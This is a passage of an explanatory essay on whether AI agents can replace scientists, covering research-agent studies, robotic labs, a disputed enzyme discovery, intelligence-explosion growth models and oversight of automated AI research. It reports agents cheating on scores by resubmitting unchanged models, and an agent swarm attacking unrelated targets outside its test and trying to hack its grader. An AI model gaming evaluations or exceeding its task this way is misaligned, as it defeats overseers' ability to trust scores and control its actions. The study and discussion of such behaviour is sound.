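Chen and colleagues had therefore done an important part of the research in advance by deciding which behaviours counted as faults, choosing tests that measured them, and checking that the tests worked. A researcher who suspects a new kind of fault has to do all this before any agent can start improving scores on the tests. The two studies also set different standards. Chen's agents had to beat a day's work by one person, while Kirgis's had to match papers that had taken teams months.

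The share of AI research that agents could take over depends on how much of it people can score reliably. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier AI development relies on open-ended research. If most of that development consists of improving results on known measures, Chen and colleagues' result is the better guide to what will happen inside AI companies. Scoring can also lead agents to cheat. Chen and colleagues caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods. Most were attempts to get a higher score by chance by resubmitting an unchanged model, and none became a method they reported.

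### Hypotheses for the laboratory

Testing an idea in a laboratory can take weeks, so many AI systems for biology only propose what to test. Google's Co-Scientist, announced in February 2025, is a set of agents built on the company's Gemini model. After a scientist states a goal, some agents propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and a tournament of simulated debates ranks the results.

José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London tested Co-Scientist on a question whose answer they had found but not yet published. The question was how certain pieces of mobile DNA spread among so many species of bacteria. Their experiments had shown that the DNA picks up tails from various viruses that infect bacteria. Within two days, Co-Scientist ranked this explanation first. The result was impressive, but the task was easier than it sounded, because the system had access to a 2023 paper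 by the same group reporting that the DNA takes tails from viruses. It only had to infer that the tails could come from a wider range of viruses. The scientists had chosen the question and confirmed the answer by experiment themselves, so the trial tested only whether the system could form a hypothesis.

Robin, built by the non-profit FutureHouse, carried out more of the research cycle. People chose the disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and listed drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs on cultured cells. Robin analysed the measurements and suggested the next round of tests, which led to ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug. The tests confirmed the effect in cultured cells, but only a clinical trial could show whether ripasudil helps patients.

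*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that people also provided Robin's data and defined what counted as success. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) likewise describes Robin and Co-Scientist as working under expert oversight. The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) puts Co-Scientist and The AI Scientist at the same level of autonomy, where AI does much of the work but people must verify it. That seems right, though the two need different kinds of verification. A reader can rerun The AI Scientist's code in an afternoon, but has to grow cells to check Robin's results.

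### Robots and beginners at the bench

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots run them, as Adam did with yeast. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that they had connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory. People set the goal of lowering the cost of making proteins with material extracted from cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed batches of reaction mixtures, a program checked that the robots could prepare them, and the measurements went back to GPT-5 for the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost was 40 per cent below the previous best.

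People still handled the reagents and improved the protocol. The companies demonstrated the saving on only one protein and confirmed it themselves. As in Chen's study, the goal was a number the system could measure after each round. The work was on a far larger scale than Adam's, but its question was at least as narrow.

Robots can also produce results faster than anyone can interpret them correctly. In 2023, researchers reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made dozens of new compounds in 17 days. Although the robots had mixed and heated the powders properly, outside chemists who examined the data argued that about two thirds of the compounds were probably known materials that the software had misidentified.

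Another approach is to have a model design something, then pay an outside laboratory to test it. In Anthropic's experiments with protein binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target, Claude's designs worked for 14 of 15 targets, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Two outside laboratories did the testing, but Anthropic reported the results. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most recent discoveries with AI have come in areas where verification is relatively fast. Binding is one of the faster things to test in biology, but finding out whether a protein makes a safe medicine takes years.

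An AI system that cannot carry out physical experiments could instead instruct a person to do them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this with 153 beginners, randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus mid-2025 language models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted a series of virology tasks. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core sequence, compared with about 7 per cent of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant either.

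Hong and colleagues' evidence is unusually careful, because they registered their analysis in advance and had independent judges decide who had succeeded. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested the models only as assistants to beginners, and those models are now more than a year old. The trial shows that models that scored well on biology exams did not give much practical help in 2025. We can't infer from it how much the models of late 2026 would help, or what an experienced technician could do with them.

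### The disputed enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unknown biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system shares some features with CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's biologists chose the subject. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that they asked Claude to search a DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent then noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic says such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

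According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic's scientists did the laboratory experiments, and the company acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme. The company claimed that Claude had recognised the pattern beside the enzyme and what that pattern might mean.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years and had found the pattern more than a year earlier, but had not published it. The group had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre raises the possibility that Anthropic trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not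 trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

Mestre may well have been first, but this wouldn't show that Claude copied him. Two groups often find the same thing independently, and nobody has produced evidence that his conversations reached the model. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's denial either. Anthropic did not describe its exact prompts. Publishing them with the agents' complete logs would help to show whether the agents found the pattern in the DNA sequences or mentioned it in their reasoning before looking at them. The logs could not rule out every influence from training, but they would be much better evidence than either side's claims.

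If the two groups really worked independently, Mestre's unpublished research also provides some confirmation that the pattern exists. No one yet knows what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told Scripps News that the results were "very interesting" but preliminary, and that they did not demonstrate gene editing. As of October, no peer-reviewed journal had published the work. At most, then, Claude searched a large database with little guidance and noticed something that specialists consider worth studying, which is a valuable part of a biologist's job but far from all of it.

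### The evidence at each stage

The table gives the strongest evidence so far for each stage of the research cycle.

| Stage | What an AI system did | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | The AI Scientist chose specific topics within machine learning | The broad subject |
| Forming a hypothesis | Co-Scientist ranked an unpublished explanation first | The question and earlier findings |
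| Running a computational study | Kirgis's agents did all the engineering | The question, the budget and one bug fix |
| Running a laboratory study | GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots tested over 36,000 mixtures | The goal, the reagents and improvements to the protocol |
| Interpreting results | Robin analysed drug tests and suggested the next round | The bench work and the criteria for success |
| Revising beliefs | Chen's agents switched methods when another scored better | The tests that produced the scores |
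| Reporting | One of three papers by The AI Scientist passed a workshop's review | The choice of papers to submit |

Different systems appear in different rows, and none has shown that it can do the whole cycle at this level. Systems seem especially poor at revising their beliefs when no score is available. Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields, which found that agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of runs and revised their beliefs after a refutation in only 26 per cent. Kirgis's agents made a related mistake when they dropped a hypothesis after one weak test. In both cases, the agents misjudged how much a result should count.

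### Are these agents built for discovery?

Bisht and colleagues argued in May 2026 that such failures result from how developers build the agents, and that larger models and better software around them won't be enough. They accept that AI is already useful as a "co-scientist" that does some of the work. They exempt mathematics, where a computer can check a proof in seconds, and focus on natural science, with the search for better battery materials as their main example.

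AI needs plentiful data and a numerical measure to improve, so people who use it drift towards problems that have both. A program can search for a battery material that conducts well, but a person has to decide whether conductivity is what holds batteries back, rather than cost or difficulty of manufacture. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41 million papers which found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers, while the range of topics that science covers shrinks by nearly 5 per cent. This finding concerns how people choose problems when they have AI tools, so it is only indirect evidence about what an agent could choose if asked.

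Some systems can already revise their own goals. In *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2025) built one with two loops. The inner loop designs molecules that score well on the current objectives, and the outer loop checks the designs for flaws and adds objectives. When the search for an antibiotic produced molecules that the body would probably break down too quickly, the system wrote a score for stability. Of the 28 molecules that Du and colleagues had made and tested, four strongly inhibited *E. coli* when combined with a substance that weakens the bacterium's outer membrane, and one of these did little harm to human cells at the effective dose. This weakens the claim that agents must accept whatever objective they receive. But people had decided to look for an antibiotic, and no result from 2025 or 2026 shows an agent choosing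 well among the problems of a whole field.

The argument from missing knowledge is stronger for laboratory work. Journals rarely publish failed experiments, and good experimenters know much that they never write down, such as which published recipe needs an unmentioned adjustment or which curve looks suspiciously smooth. A language model trained on papers therefore learns little of either. In a 2016 study that Bisht and colleagues cite, a program trained on a laboratory's unpublished failures was better than experienced chemists at predicting the right conditions for making new crystals.

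That study also suggests a remedy, because a self-driving laboratory records every failure. Thousands of GPT-5's mixtures must have performed badly, and those results were available for the next round. Robots may supply the missing records of failure wherever experiments are cheap and quick. Tacit skill is harder to record, and people still had to handle the reagents at Ginkgo. The poor results of Hong's beginners are consistent with the models lacking tacit knowledge, though the beginners may also have asked the wrong questions.

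Bisht and colleagues tested whether AI systems all have the same ideas by asking 12 models from four companies to propose follow-up hypotheses for about a hundred papers in materials science and biology. In materials science, ten hypotheses from a single model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten hypotheses from ten different models contained only 3.6, so consulting several companies' models adds little variety. The researchers attribute the similarity to training that makes models agreeable to human raters, which pushes answers towards the consensus. The experiment did not compare the models with scientists, however, and ten scientists who had just read the same paper might also propose similar hypotheses.

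In Chen's results for sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods that the agents proposed used the same basic technique. Yet an AI judge gave the agents' winning method 39 points for novelty and the human ideas 36. When two additional agents had to discard any idea the judge found unoriginal, the winner's novelty score rose to 64. An AI judge may rate ideas poorly, but the sameness can be reduced. Agents that explored more widely scored no better, so the sameness did them little harm. It would matter more in a field without a score, where a whole community could follow the same wrong idea for years.

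The complaint about benchmarks is largely correct. Bisht and colleagues describe models that got top marks on questions about chest X-rays without seeing the X-rays. Most benchmarks also ask for a single answer, whereas an investigation lasts months and changes direction. But a bad benchmark only weakens claims of autonomy and doesn't show that agents lack it. Several of the studies above avoid the problem by using unpublished questions and expert graders, or by making the molecules and testing them. Their results are mixed, so better tests don't uniformly support the sceptics.

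The weakest part of the argument is the claim that more capable models won't help much. Bisht and colleagues rely on a finding that a model's own reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variation in agents' success, and the software around it only 1.5 per cent. This is a good reason to expect little from better software, but it suggests that better models could help a great deal. Kirgis and colleagues likewise found that the same model did better work when it reasoned for longer, though its main faults remained.

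Bisht and colleagues also believe that people and AI do the best work together. Queen and colleagues found some support for this: their system built a better predictor of the effects of protein mutations when scientists could edit or replace its hypotheses between rounds than when it worked alone. Only one of 106 published methods beat that predictor. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from human ideas, but their researchers contributed only once, before there were any results. Queen's scientists kept changing the direction as evidence came in, which is closer to what the head of a laboratory does.

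## Would replacing scientists speed up technological progress?

Replacing accountants with machines saves a company money, but machines that replaced its scientists could also work out how to build better and cheaper machines, which could then do more research. Many people regard the replacement of scientists as a turning point because of this possible feedback loop. The argument applies to AI that can do essentially all the research a field needs, as PASTA would, and that is cheap enough to run in great numbers.

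### Scarce scientists and copied software

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, far better than any person at every intellectual activity, which is close to what people now call superintelligence. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes Good's conclusion that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. "Intelligence explosion" now usually means a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress keeps accelerating.

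Karnofsky makes a similar argument that assumes only that machines can be as capable as people. He thinks a shortage of human minds limits innovation. Raising and educating a scientist takes more than twenty years, but anyone with enough computers could copy an equally able program in minutes, run it faster, or keep it only until a task is done. Some of the copies' ideas would make further copies cheaper, and others would earn the money to pay for them. He thinks today's computers have not started this loop because people still have to do part of the work, and the number of people grows slowly.

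A similar feedback loop may have operated among humans. Ord describes a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the population grew faster when it was larger. The usual explanation is that more people have more ideas, and the resulting technology feeds more people. This loop broke in modern times, when richer families began to have fewer children. Machine researchers could restore it, because companies would presumably build more of them whenever that was profitable.

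In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. They expect AI that can substitute for researchers to produce a century of technological progress in under ten years. At that pace, the progress made between 1925 and the 1969 Moon landing would have been complete by 1929.

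The comparison of growth rates matters only if the systems can substitute for researchers. A million copies of a system that gives up on good ideas too early would contribute much less than a million scientists would. Even if the systems can replace researchers, more research does not always bring proportionally more progress.

### The equation for new ideas

Economists often describe the relation between research and progress with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

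dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, which economists measure by what the ideas make possible, such as the number of transistors on a chip. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate at which new ideas add to that stock. L is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that represents how productive they are.

The exponent λ shows how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of new ideas. If it is 0.5, doubling them raises the rate by only about 40%, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work.

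The exponent φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is 1, a fixed number of researchers can keep improving a technology by the same percentage each year. If φ is 0, they add the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. If φ is negative, the absolute amount shrinks too.

The evidence suggests that φ is usually below 1. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Progress in chips stayed steady only because companies kept hiring more researchers. The study also found that research productivity had declined in farming and medicine.

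This doesn't necessarily rule out an explosion, because better chips and software might increase the number of machine researchers, whereas the number of human researchers grows for reasons that have little to do with how good chips are.

### When ideas produce researchers

Suppose A measures the efficiency of AI software, and machines do all the research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many machine researchers. L is then proportional to A, so we can replace L with kA, where k is a constant:

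dA/dt = δ × (kA)^λ × A^φ = δk^λ × A^(λ + φ)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δk^λ × A^(λ + φ − 1)

If λ + φ is greater than 1, the exponent is positive, and growth speeds up as A rises. If the sum is exactly 1, growth stays at a constant percentage rate. If it is less than 1, growth slows, even though the number of researchers keeps rising.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works through a case in which λ + φ is greater than 1. It uses λ = 1.40 and φ = −0.01, the averages of estimates for three subfields of AI, so the sum is 1.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace, the second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After nine doublings,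 or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

If λ = 0.7 and φ = 0, the case falls below the line, and each doubling takes 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months again, but the second takes 5.5 months and the ninth about two years. Nine doublings make the software 512 times as efficient, but they take almost nine years, and by then growth has fallen to less than a sixth of its original rate.

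Researchers don't know whether λ + φ is above 1 for AI. As long as φ is below 1, this is the same as asking whether the ratio λ/(1 − φ), called r, is above 1. When a technology improves steadily, r equals its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Chip density doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, so r was roughly 5. A feedback loop can therefore accelerate even when ideas are becoming much harder to find. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of only about a third.

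The central estimates of r for the three AI subfields are between 1.2 and 1.9. However, two of the three 90 per cent credible intervals extend below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7. The estimates approximate research effort by the number of people publishing papers. They also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some gains attributed to better software may have needed more hardware. Chan and colleagues say this would make the estimates too high. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make them too low.

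A λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6. Jones's model assumes λ is at most 1. Setting λ to 1 while keeping the same ratio r gives a φ of about 0.28, and progress takes about 23 months instead of 17 to become ten times as fast. The conclusion still holds with this change, but a modest fall in r would overturn it.

Progress could also surge temporarily below the line. If automation multiplied research effort by ten overnight, a λ of 0.7 would make progress about five times as fast at first (10^0.7), before the speed-up began to fade. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) therefore considers the size of the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of efficiency, as well as the returns to further research. It estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that such an explosion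 would compress more than three years of AI progress into one.

### Why the curve cannot go to infinity

Taken literally, the case above the line produces infinitely many doublings in about 19 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. Something must slow the doublings before then, and he argues that it may well be the time needed to go once around the loop, which he calls the generation time.

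In the example, the ninth doubling takes about 16 days. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so improvements at this pace couldn't each require a full training run. Developers can improve an existing model after its main training, but nobody knows how much this can improve it. Ord shows that if every generation takes at least some fixed amount of time, AI can't reach infinite capability by any date, however large each improvement is.

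Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity by a particular date, for example when the exponent itself rises exponentially. A minimum generation time therefore makes that outcome less likely, but it does not prevent enormous gains. If each generation took three months and made AI research ten times as productive, society would still have very little time to adjust.

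### If one tenth of the work stays slow

A more general objection is that some parts of research will not speed up. Suppose machines take over 90 per cent of the work in a 100-week project, and the other 10 per cent takes as long as before. If the machines do their share instantly, the project takes ten weeks, so it can go at most ten times faster. If they do their share ten times faster than before, the project takes 19 weeks (9 + 10), a speed-up of about 5.3. Improving the machines further would then less than double the project's speed.

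The limit on the speed-up depends heavily on the size of the slow part. If the slow part is 30 per cent of the work, the whole can go at most 3.3 times as fast, and if it is 1 per cent, at most 100 times. MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, which requires the slow part to be no more than about a tenth of the work that progress depends on.

**Experiments.** Better thinking does not speed up the physical parts of an experiment, such as growing yeast. A typical experiment by the robot Adam took four days, and most of that time would remain even if planning and analysis were instant. But a better scientist can choose more informative experiments, as Adam's predecessor did, and a bigger laboratory can run many at once. Running experiments in parallel helps less when each one depends on the result of the last, or needs something like a new particle accelerator.

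**Computing power.** AI research also needs experiments, which run on expensive chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing went into final training runs and most of the rest went into experiments. If a company with a thousand researchers added a million machine researchers but no chips, each researcher would have about a thousandth as much computing power for experiments as before.

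Whether this would stop an explosion depends on how large the experiments have to be, which the existing evidence doesn't settle. Chan and colleagues report that a software-driven explosion appears impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software wouldn't help then, because it would reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and machines might learn to do this better.

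**Clinical trials.** Suppose a new drug takes twelve years to develop, including seven for human trials and regulatory review. If AI did everything else instantly, the drug would arrive only 1.7 times as fast (12 ÷ 7). But AI could also increase the number of drugs that arrive each year, because about nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If better science raised the success rate from one in ten to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, though each would still take seven years to test and review. Patients would benefit greatly, but progress would still be slow where each discovery depends on the last.

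Institutional procedures can slow the adoption of new technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that in 2020 American regulators met to consider Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its final trial results, partly because they had to give 15 days' public notice of the meeting. A government could shorten such delays in an emergency, but building factories and training staff are harder to speed up.

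Defenders of the growth argument can also reply that the slow share is not fixed. Once planning is cheap, companies have a strong reason to invest in faster instruments and in ways to avoid the slow step. Halving the slow tenth would double the limit to twentyfold. According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson, Halperin and others used a model to find that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks, though the model doesn't show that automation will be fast enough.

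The bottleneck objection therefore seems strong against claims of unlimited acceleration but much weaker against claims of a severalfold speed-up. It also suggests that progress would be uneven. Mathematics and computer science would probably advance much faster than medicine because they need few slow experiments.

### How strong is the loop inside AI companies?

AI R&D has fewer physical bottlenecks than most research, and its results can improve the machines that do it within weeks, so it is the most plausible place for an explosion to start. Cunningham and eight other economists set out a way to measure whether one has started. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI alone would make AI progress speed up even if a company stopped adding staff and computing power.

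Their test uses a feedback loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort leads to better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of these three effects, and progress accelerates if it is greater than 1.

Two of the three effects have rough estimates. Making algorithms 1 per cent more efficient adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been roughly tripling each year, so 1 per cent more effort produces about 1 per cent more efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 0.065 points must therefore add 1 per cent to research effort, or about 15 per cent per point.

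Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point in a model's score has recently raised engineers' productivity by about 9 per cent at most. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 that made engineers little or no faster. Staff at Anthropic later estimated that AI made them four times as productive, which is about 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points. At that rate, a 1 per cent improvement leads to another of 0.6 per cent, then 0.36 per cent, and the gains keep shrinking towards zero.

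The fourfold figure is probably much too high, as Cunningham and colleagues accept. Redwood Research's estimate of 1.55 would imply less than 3 per cent per point. However, both figures are averages over more than a year, and a point gained now may help considerably more than one gained in early 2025.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If research effort still only triples, this would lower the threshold from 15 to about 7 per cent, and the 9 per cent estimate would be above it. A slower estimate of 2.5 times a year would raise the threshold to about 18 per cent. The calculation shows what companies should measure, but it is weak evidence about whether a self-sustaining acceleration has begun.

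The measured speed-up at Anthropic doesn't settle this either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI, like the one used for epidemics, which is above 1 when improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. Progress can be rapid while this number is below 1, for example because a company is buying more chips. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices progress accelerating.

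### How an acceleration could stop

Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's computing needs to zero would halve the total, and then progress would stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also point out that some improvements have a limit. A program that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

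An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might rapidly get better at improving algorithms, and at mathematics and programming, where machines can check their own answers, without improving nearly as much at medicine or management. The loop needs only the skills that AI research uses. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in these skills is more likely in the near term than one in the broad abilities that would transform the economy. An AI company could then replace its own researchers years before anyone could replace biologists. Narrow progress could still spread to other fields if, for instance, AI found a way to learn new subjects from far fewer examples.

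Growing revenue could strengthen the loop, as Karnofsky expected, because companies can spend it on chips and data. This takes longer than changing software because it requires building factories and data centres. Local opposition can also stop construction, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

In a note on the findings, two of the nine economists, both at METR, list several ways an acceleration could fade. They don't consider the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

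### The warning of September 2026

Chan and colleagues' paper attracted attention partly because its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the methods behind current AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that fits years of AI progress into months or less. This standard is far lower than infinite growth, but higher than the doubling of progress in Anthropic's safety policy.

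They think the existing evidence is consistent with such an explosion, and that it deserves urgent preparation. They base this on the estimates of r and on the number of machine researchers a company could run. They calculate that OpenAI's computers can produce about 10 trillion tokens a day. Models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a person a working day, so the computers could do the daily work of about 20 million people. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies currently employ thousands of researchers.

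The estimate assumes that a system as good as an expert would need about as much computation as today's systems. This may be optimistic, because the token count comes from models that were not experts, and difficult problems tend to need much more computation. If the 20 million systems were copies of one model, they might also have less varied ideas than 20 million people. But even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, the remaining 20,000 would outnumber many companies' research staff.

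Chan and colleagues discuss four obstacles: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that simply take time. They have numerical estimates for diminishing returns, mixed evidence on shortages, and very little direct evidence on the other two. They also accept Cunningham and colleagues' finding that AI has not yet reached the required threshold, though they expect newer systems to be approaching it.

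The paper gives good reasons to take an intelligence explosion seriously, but weaker reasons to expect one. Its calculation of a tenfold acceleration within 18 months assumes that machines have replaced all human researchers, that r stays well above 1, and that no other bottleneck appears. The endorsements from Pachocki and Clark add some weight because they can see evidence that outsiders cannot, but their companies are also trying to automate research, which gives them an incentive to believe it will work.

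Many other researchers take the idea seriously. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, reports that 53 per cent of respondents to a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50 per cent likely. The survey described an intelligence explosion as technological progress becoming more than ten times faster in less than five years because AI had automated most research. A workshop report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a wider range of views, including the view that AI in research is a mundane extension of existing software tools.

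### Would ordinary work matter more?

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (March 2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, argued that the largest economic gains from AI would come from machines doing ordinary work throughout the economy, not from research. The United States spends only about 3.5 per cent of its national income on research and development, while more than half of it goes to workers. Much past growth also came without new research, from giving workers more and better machines and from spreading existing methods.

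They also argued that widespread automation would probably already be changing the economy by the time AI could fully replace scientists. Researchers handle equipment, coordinate with colleagues and deal with unexpected problems, and a machine that could do all of this could probably do many other jobs too.

Spending is an imperfect guide to what research is worth, because other people can copy a discovery without paying its inventor. A discovery can also raise output for generations, whereas a machine that takes over an ordinary job raises output once, unless people use the extra output to build more machines. Erdil and Barnett can reply that people would build more machines. If machines could do nearly all work, including building other machines, the economy could grow very quickly even if science advanced no faster.

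Erdil and Barnett's point about the order of events seems right for laboratory science, but less so for AI research. By late 2026, agents were doing much of the engineering at AI companies, while robots still could not run an ordinary laboratory without help. Erdil and Barnett too have a commercial interest in being right, because shortly after writing the essay they co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate ordinary work.

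### Would anyone notice the threshold?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a decisive threshold. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that a technology changes society in several steps. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations gradually learn to use them. Better AI speeds up mainly the first step, while the others depend on how quickly people, laws and organisations change.

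Electricity is the usual example of a delay between a new technology and the productivity gains it brings. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but American factories saw large gains only in the 1920s. At first, owners replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

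In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The first nuclear test was a milestone because it was unmistakable and its consequences followed directly. No such clear event would mark the creation of AGI, and its effects might take decades to appear. They therefore see little reason for governments or businesses to plan around its arrival.

Recent evidence gives this view some support. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three. But these answers concern AI that assists people, and executives may be poor judges of what a system that works without people would do.

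Slow diffusion is a much weaker objection to acceleration inside AI companies. The developers of a new model are also its first users, and they don't need a regulator's permission to let it write code. OpenAI's researchers greatly increased their use of agents within a few months. If AI speeds up its own development enough, it could become far more capable while most of the economy is still learning to use earlier models. For example, a hospital might have access to an AI that designs excellent drugs but still have to wait years for clinical trials.

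## What else would be at stake for society?

Scientists do more for society than speed up technology. They check one another's work, and because few people have their skills, few can misuse those skills. Machines that took over research would change this even if technology advanced no faster. Most of the consequences are still only predicted, but researchers have begun to measure a few.

### Oversight of machine-led research

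Losing track of what AI systems are doing would matter most in AI research, because the results shape the next system. Suppose agents design a training method, run the experiments and write the report, and people approve the method because the scores are good. If the agents raised the scores without achieving what the company wanted, the flaw passes into the next model, which helps design its successor. After several rounds, people might not understand the methods well enough to find where the flaw came in.

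Parts of this process already exist. Anthropic's employees can't read everything their agents produce, one Claude model has written training data for another, and a computer verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone fully understood it. Agents have also interfered with the scores people use to supervise them. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents that was supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the agents attacked targets unrelated to the task and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated them. He accepts that the damage was minimal, but fears that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

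Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, expects AI to automate AI research soon. He warns in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) that progress in medicine and weapons could then be too fast for people to understand or oversee. He reasons that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis. This argument is weak because Claude could use the proof checker Lean to find out whether a step was wrong, whereas the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed mainly at judging which ideas deserved more work.

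People also probably don't need to read everything, since they can check samples and have other models look for errors. But random samples often miss rare flaws. If one of a thousand changes is dangerous and people read fifty at random, they have a 5 per cent chance of seeing it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends that developers keep a thorough understanding of the safety-critical details of training and testing, even when machines do the work. It also recommends that developers be able to detect agents that misuse the company's computers, for example by starting an unauthorised training run. The paper concedes that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful human approval.

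In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but thinks people understand the resulting speed-up and risks much less well. That seems right. METR found that Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, which suggests that people had not yet lost control of the research by October.

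### Scarce expertise as a brake on weapons

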